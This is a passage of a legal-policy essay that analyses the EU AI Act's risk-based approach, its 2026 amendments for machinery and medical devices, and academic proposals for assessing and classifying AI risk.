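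Vecellio Segate and Daly's proposal does not depend on it, however. The Machinery Regulation is mainly about what manufacturers sell, and they were worried about what happens in the workplace afterwards. Waiting also has a drawback under the Collingridge dilemma. It helps lawmakers learn, but employers may meanwhile build their workplaces around robots and resist later changes. Mahler's advice is sensible as long as somebody is monitoring how the existing laws perform.

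### What changed for machinery in 2026

In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union changed how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation relate, before the Machinery Regulation applied in full and before any high-risk duties had taken effect. They acknowledged that applying both laws to machinery might lead to overlaps, as Mahler had argued. According to an article also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that deals with occupational safety and standards, the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

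The amendment moves machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. For those in Section B, Article 6(1) still determines which AI systems are high-risk, but the duties come from product law. The Commission therefore has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on human oversight and logs, and apply by 2 August 2028.

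The emergency stop Mahler discusses is still high-risk, but his finding that its manufacturer must follow two sets of high-risk rules is out of date. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. This saves less than it might seem because, as Mahler had already explained, the assessment would follow the Machinery Regulation's procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added.

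The retention periods remain a problem too. The Commission must also reflect Article 19 of the AI Act, which sets the six-month minimum, in a regulation that already has a one-year rule. Unless it merges the two, manufacturers will face the same duplication within one law.

The amendment also clarifies what counts as a safety component. For example, AI used solely for convenience or better performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that finds a robot the quickest route might therefore not be a safety component, but it would be if an error could make the robot hit a patient. Under the amendment, a third-party assessment does not trigger Article 6(1) if it is required only for a reason, such as radio interference, that does not affect health or safety.

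### The chatbot gap is still open

Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the link that Hauglid and Mahler described in 2023 still exists in the Act as adopted and amended. A therapy chatbot in class I is not high-risk under Article 6(1), and the status of a simple transcription tool still depends on the definition of a medical device.

The adopted Annex III changes the position of some chatbots because it includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A therapy chatbot that infers a patient's mood from the face or voice may therefore be high-risk, whatever its medical device class. This entry does not cover a chatbot that processes only text, even if it produces the same conclusions about the patient.

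The Commission proposed going further in December 2025, with a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would also move devices to Section B. Medical Device Network reported that the Parliament supported such a move in March 2026, but according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Parliament and the Council agreed in May to leave it out of the Omnibus. Their agreement requires the Commission, by August 2027, to specify where equivalent product rules can replace AI Act duties and to publish guidelines on combining the two sets of rules. Both measures are for systems that are already high-risk, so they do not affect a chatbot in class I.

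The revision of the Medical Device Regulation, which is still under negotiation, includes a new version of Rule 11 that could affect the chatbot. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that a Commission speaker said the aim was to align the classes with clinical risk and keep software out of higher classes when its impact on patients is limited. This would probably leave more AI devices in class I and so outside Article 6(1). Therapy chatbots could instead end up in a higher class, because the international scheme that the Commission wants to follow has a category for software that treats patients. COCIR, in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, complains that key terms in the proposal are too open to interpretation. COCIR represents manufacturers, but the dispute over Rule 22 also shows that a few words can affect how a device is classified.

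The Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, as RAPS reported in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but doctors have also objected. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) wants the AI Act to keep applying to medical devices and argues that further guidance can help companies without changing the law. Guidance could clear up the uncertainty about Rule 22, but it cannot make a class I device high-risk under Article 6(1). The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union (2026).

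## 2025–2026: several meanings of risk in the adopted Act

After the EU adopted the AI Act, Mahler returned to its approach to risk in *Risk Narrative* (2025), a chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues. He counted 776 uses of the word "risk" in the Act and its annexes, more than twice as many as in the Proposal. He accepts that the Act deals with risk, but argues that it does so through a patchwork of strategies, and that the "risk-based approach" is largely a narrative that makes them look like a single method.

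### Risk regulation and risk-based regulation

Mahler borrows from regulatory theory the distinction between risk regulation, which aims to control or reduce a risk, and risk-based regulation, which adjusts the strictness of the rules to how risky an activity seems. The AI Act contains both. Requiring the provider of a CV-screening tool to look for bias and reduce it is risk regulation, while exempting the provider of a spam filter from that duty is risk-based regulation. The distinction gives Mahler clearer terms for his earlier thesis that the risk levels mainly keep the law proportionate.

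Mahler's example is road traffic. A government could label tanks an "unacceptable risk" and ban civilians from driving them. Cars would be "high-risk" and need registration and safety checks, electric scooters would be "limited risk" with a few rules on parking, and bicycles would be "minimal risk". Most countries already treat these vehicles differently without such labels, so adding them would not change the rules. Many other laws also set stricter rules for special categories, as the GDPR does for sensitive data. He concludes that the risk framing is optional, because the graduated duties follow from the need for proportionality.

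The example works for the labels, but the AI Act lacks the evidence that supports traffic law. A government could defend its treatment of cars and bicycles with decades of accident statistics. Risk labels suggest that somebody has assessed the risks using such evidence, so they raise expectations even if they don't change the rules.

Lawmakers still use the phrase "risk-based approach" in the way Mahler described, as a reason for imposing fewer duties. In the 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, they narrowed the definition of a safety component because the old one could extend the high-risk category "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach".

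### A bridge between product safety and fundamental rights

The AI Act grew out of product safety law, but it also aims to protect fundamental rights. Mahler argues that the concept of risk connects these two fields, in which lawyers reason about harm very differently.

Product safety law, which covers goods such as machinery, toys and lifts, assumes that engineers can identify a hazard and estimate how often it will cause an accident, often from data on past accidents. Mahler's example is an AI-driven surgical robot that could injure a patient. Suppose such a robot has injured 3 patients in 10,000 operations, and its manufacturer expects new software to reduce this to 1. Hospitals can check that prediction by counting injuries. The Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity suits this case well.

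Fundamental rights lawyers usually ask whether somebody has interfered with a right and whether there are good enough reasons for it, not how probable a violation is. For example, a hiring tool might recommend 30% of men for an interview but only 20% of women. The gap is easy to measure, but it is open to argument whether it amounts to unlawful discrimination. The employer may say that the criterion behind the gap serves a legitimate aim, and the applicants may reply that a fairer criterion would have served it just as well.

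The contrast is slightly overstated. Statistics often matter in discrimination cases, and the number of injuries alone doesn't determine whether the surgical robot is acceptable, since ordinary surgery also injures people. The main difference is that people mostly agree on what counts as a surgical injury but may disagree on whether the applicants were wronged.

The Act refers to "risks to fundamental rights", which brings discrimination into the same procedure as mechanical failure. Recital 5 supports this by including immaterial harm, such as psychological and societal harm. Mahler points out that the EU could instead have turned ethical principles for AI into binding principles based on rights, as the Council of Europe did in its Framework Convention on AI.

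The bridge has a drawback that Grozdanovski and De Cooman identified when they described the Proposal's risks as threats of human rights violations that are difficult to quantify. Their description is overstated for the surgical robot but right for the hiring tool. Mahler also cites the American law professor Margot Kaminski, who objects that relying on companies' own risk assessments leaves less room for individual rights and ways to seek redress. In the hiring example, the provider initially decides how large a gap is tolerable. A rejected applicant has no say in that assessment, though she can still sue under discrimination law because the Act leaves existing remedies intact.

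### The risk pyramid and the legal text

The European Commission says on its website that the AI Act "defines 4 levels of risk". The usual diagram is a pyramid, with unacceptable risk at the top, followed by high, limited and minimal risk. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI had only two categories, high-risk and other. Mahler suggests that the pyramid may have come from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which had published a similar one.

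Mahler sees why the pyramid diagram caught on. A risk matrix, like the one for his Powergen case, looks roughly like a pyramid when turned on its side, so the diagram suggests that somebody has calculated the risks. It also gives the public a "graphical user interface" for a long and difficult law, an idea he had explored in his 2012 talk on legal texts.

His objection is that most of the pyramid is missing from the Act's operative provisions. They draw only two distinctions by risk:

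- AI systems are either high-risk or not.
- General-purpose AI models either present systemic risk or do not.

Article 5 prohibits certain practices without calling them an unacceptable risk. Article 50 imposes transparency duties without mentioning limited risk, and minimal risk is not a legal category either.

The recitals, which explain the Act but do not impose duties, complicate this. Recital 26 calls for a ban on "certain unacceptable AI practices", which describes the practices rather than a level of risk. But Recital 179 gives the "unacceptable risk" of the prohibited practices as the reason for applying the prohibitions early. Mahler is therefore right about Article 5 but goes too far when he writes that the Act avoids this terminology. Recital 46 also says that the requirements for high-risk systems should ensure that they "do not pose unacceptable risks". In the pyramid, an unacceptable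 risk leads to a ban, whereas Recital 46 uses the term for a risk that lawful high-risk systems must avoid. This inconsistency supports Mahler's broader argument more than Recital 179 weakens it.

The names of the levels also vary. A 2026 Commission report, available from the Council of the European Union, still lists four categories but calls the third "transparency risk".

The new ban on "nudification" apps fits the pyramid poorly as well. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a provider may not market a system intended to make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers other image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A provider can therefore take one of these other generators out of the prohibited category by adding effective safeguards, which means that risk management plays a role at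 the top of the pyramid, where the diagram shows only a ban.

Mahler also objects that the Commission published too little evidence for its choice of high-risk uses. Its impact assessment indicates that it considered risk scenarios, but it published no risk tables or estimates of probability or severity. Mahler finds the criteria for adding new uses relevant, but not systematic enough for an outsider to verify the result. He concludes that the categories reflect political negotiation and value judgements, which he considers legitimate but not what he would expect from a "clearly defined risk-based approach".

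Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) found the same gap. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, they looked at the documents from the impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines and found no specific method for calculating risk. But they disagree with Mahler about the number of risk levels. They count three, because they accept "unacceptable" as a level and leave out only "limited".

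### General-purpose models on a separate track

The pyramid sorts AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. General-purpose AI models, such as the model behind a chatbot, have no single purpose, so they do not fit this scheme. Some versions of the diagram show them as a grey layer under the pyramid, with arrows pointing up to the systems that companies build from them. Mahler notes that this layer is of a different type from the others and does not represent a level of risk.

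Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave), and must reduce the risks they find. As adopted, Article 51 presumes that a model has the capabilities that trigger these duties if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This threshold measures computing effort, which may indicate how capable a model is, but it does not measure the probability or severity of any harm.

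The two tracks are independent. A company may use a model above the threshold in a spam filter, which is not high-risk, and a much smaller model in a hiring tool, which is high-risk. Which of the two has the higher risk level under the Act depends on whether one compares the models or the systems.

Ebers (2024) asks whether the rules on general-purpose models contradict the risk-based approach. They are consistent with that approach as Mahler defines it, because they impose stricter duties on models that seem more dangerous. However, they contradict the pyramid's idea of a single scale for all AI.

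### One system with three answers

At the end of the chapter, Mahler asks what risk level a given AI system has. The answer depends on which article one reads. The hiring tool, with invented figures, can illustrate this.

Annex III lists recruitment, so the tool is high-risk under Article 6 unless its provider can show that an exception applies. In testing, the tool recommends 30% of men and 20% of women. The provider retrains it, narrows the gap to two percentage points, and considers the remaining gap an "acceptable" residual risk under Article 9. A year later, employers are using the tool on many applicants who have taken career breaks, and the gap has grown to nine points. A market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already on sale, may find that the tool "presents a risk" under Article 79.

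| Term | Who decides? | What do they assess? |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk (Article 6) | The legislator, subject to exceptions that the provider may claim | Hiring tools as a category |
| Acceptable residual risk (Article 9) | The provider | This tool, after safeguards |
| Presents a risk (Article 79) | The authority | This tool, in use |
| Serious risk (Regulation 2019/1020) | The authority | Whether the risk requires rapid intervention |

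The last term comes from the EU's general law on market surveillance. The European Union Agency for Railways defines it, also by combining probability and severity, but with its own threshold. Mahler finds it unclear how this term relates to the AI Act's categories, and calls the overall result a "risk-regulatory cacophony".

One can reply that these terms refer to different things at different stages. Cars as a category are dangerous enough to need registration, a particular car can pass its inspection, and its brakes can fail a year later. All three can be true without making traffic law incoherent. Mahler accepts much of this, since he says that the level of risk depends on the context and on who is assessing it. The reply works for Articles 6 and 9, because "high-risk" describes a category of uses before any safeguards, while "acceptable" describes one product after them.

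It is less convincing for Articles 9 and 79. Mahler writes that the Act defines no threshold for when a system "presents a risk", but Article 79 borrows its definition from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which covers products whose potential harm goes beyond what is "considered reasonable and acceptable" for their intended purpose. That is a threshold, though not a numerical one. It is also close to the one the provider has already applied under Article 9, since both depend on whether the risk is acceptable.

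In the example, the provider and the authority reach different answers because the facts have changed. But they could also disagree about the original gap of two points. They would then be giving opposite answers to nearly the same question, with no common method for settling the disagreement. Article 82 expressly covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk, and the authority must then require corrective measures. A provider can therefore do everything Article 9 requires and still have to change its product.

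The category also affects what the authority can do. Article 79 covers all AI systems but requires corrective action only if a system breaks the Act's rules, while Article 82 covers only high-risk systems. A therapy chatbot in the lowest medical device class may present a real risk to patients without breaking any rule in the AI Act. Neither article would then let the authority require corrective action, so it would have to rely on other product safety law. This is a stronger example of incoherence than Mahler's own, because the system's abstract risk category determines how the authority can respond to a concrete danger.

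### Scenarios and weights

If the trouble is that nobody has a method, one remedy is to supply it. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, proposed one while the Act was still a draft. They adapted it from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and later climate research. Climate scientists do not treat a flood as equally risky everywhere, because the damage depends on who lives near the river and whether there are defences. In the same way, Novelli and colleagues assess an AI system in a particular scenario, based on four factors:

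- the hazard, such as biased data or an opaque model
- the exposure, meaning the people and values that the system could affect
- the vulnerability of those people, for example because of poverty
- the response, meaning safeguards that already exist

These factors can make each other worse. In the paper's example, a court uses AI to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Poor data may produce wrong predictions about an ethnic minority, and an opaque model makes the errors harder to notice. Judges who do not understand the tool may rely on it too much. The same software would be less risky in a court where the lawyers can inspect the data and challenge the result.

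Novelli and colleagues then use a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy to test whether the resulting risk category is proportionate. The formula divides the burden on the interest that the AI serves by the importance of the interest that the rules protect. For a ban, they score the interference with public safety at 16, on a scale of 1, 2, 4 and 16, and give safety a general weight of 4. The competing principle, that people should be punished only for what they are guilty of, gets 4 for its importance in this case and 4 for its general weight.

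(16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4

They consider a result between 1 and 4 proportionate. The burden may weigh up to four times as much as the protection because they want to exclude only "grossly disproportionate" measures. If one of the fours in the denominator were a 2, the result would be 8 and the ban would fail the test.

So the outcome depends on numbers that the formula cannot provide. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fix compulsory values for fundamental rights in advance, and that attempts to rank these rights have failed. The calculation can still show where two people disagree.

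Novelli and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is to let the same system fall into different risk categories in different scenarios. The category would then match the actual risk more closely, but a provider could no longer look up its duties in a list. They concede that the extra work could deter investment in the short run. They think the method is more practical for claiming an exception from the high-risk category and for the provider's own risk management.

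### Severity first

Gasiola and colleagues think that measuring risk and protecting fundamental rights are compatible. They read the Act as balancing interests in two steps. The lawmaker first weighs the potential harm against the purpose of the system. This explains why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The lawmaker then weighs the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation and chooses among a ban, mandatory requirements and no intervention.

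The Act's definition of risk leaves room for a provider to choose which event to measure, so it could truthfully report very different probabilities for the same system. If a hiring tool makes a discriminatory error in 1 of every 10,000 applications, the probability for a single applicant is 0.01%. If the tool handles 50,000 independent applications a year, the probability of at least one such error is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or more than 99%.

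There is no obvious unit for measuring how severe a harm is. An EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred to a third country, but damage to democracy is hard to price. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, using the choices that courts and lawmakers have already made between competing interests.

The Act leaves the "combination" of probability and severity just as open. The simplest method is to multiply the two for each possible harm and add up the results. But this can understate rare, severe harms. A harm with a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 0.1% scores 1, while a harm with a severity of 10 and a probability of 50% scores 5. With a threshold of 3, only the milder harm would count as high-risk.

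Gasiola and colleagues therefore favour assessing severity first and estimating probability only for harms that are severe enough. Their proposal to rank harms also supports this order. A ranking shows which harm is worse but not by how much, so multiplying a rank by a probability is not meaningful, while a severity cut-off needs only the ranking.

They believe the Act already works this way. Annex III lists uses with potentially severe effects, and a provider can then argue under Article 6(3) that its own system poses no significant risk. This is a fair description of Annex III, but it fits regulated products less well, since a therapy chatbot can fall outside the high-risk category under Article 6(1) however severe the possible harm.

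Gasiola and colleagues' most useful warning is about what they call "risk hacking", where a provider that benefits from a low classification can choose whichever interpretation suits it, or avoid collecting data that might reveal harm. If it runs 50 tests and sees no harm, it may report a probability of zero, although that result is compatible with a true rate of almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, and warn against leaving the choice of method to providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems). They do not say how much risk is acceptable, and they describe the choice of method as political, a view close to Mahler's.

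### "Category A systems"

Mahler suggests that the EU could have avoided some of the confusion more simply by using a neutral name, such as "regulated AI systems" or "Category A systems", much as it left risk labels out of the Machinery Regulation. The term "high-risk" can lead people to confuse a legal category with the danger of a particular product. It also makes a hiring tool and a surgical robot sound alike, although they can cause very different harms. With a neutral name, providers would no longer have to explain to customers that a "high-risk" system has an acceptable risk.

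The suggested names also have problems. "Regulated AI systems" is misleading because the Act also regulates chatbots and image generators that are not high-risk. The public would learn nothing from "Category A", and could mistake it for a good rating because A is the best grade on an EU energy label. Mahler values the risk framing because it makes the law easier to understand. A job applicant who hears that an employer is using a high-risk system at least learns there is something to ask about.

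A neutral name such as "Category A" could also make lawmakers less accountable. As long as they call a use high-risk, critics such as Mahler and Ebers can ask them for evidence of the risk. Lawmakers could more easily add a use to Category A without such evidence. The EU could avoid this by publishing its reasons for listing each use, which would also help if it keeps the current name.
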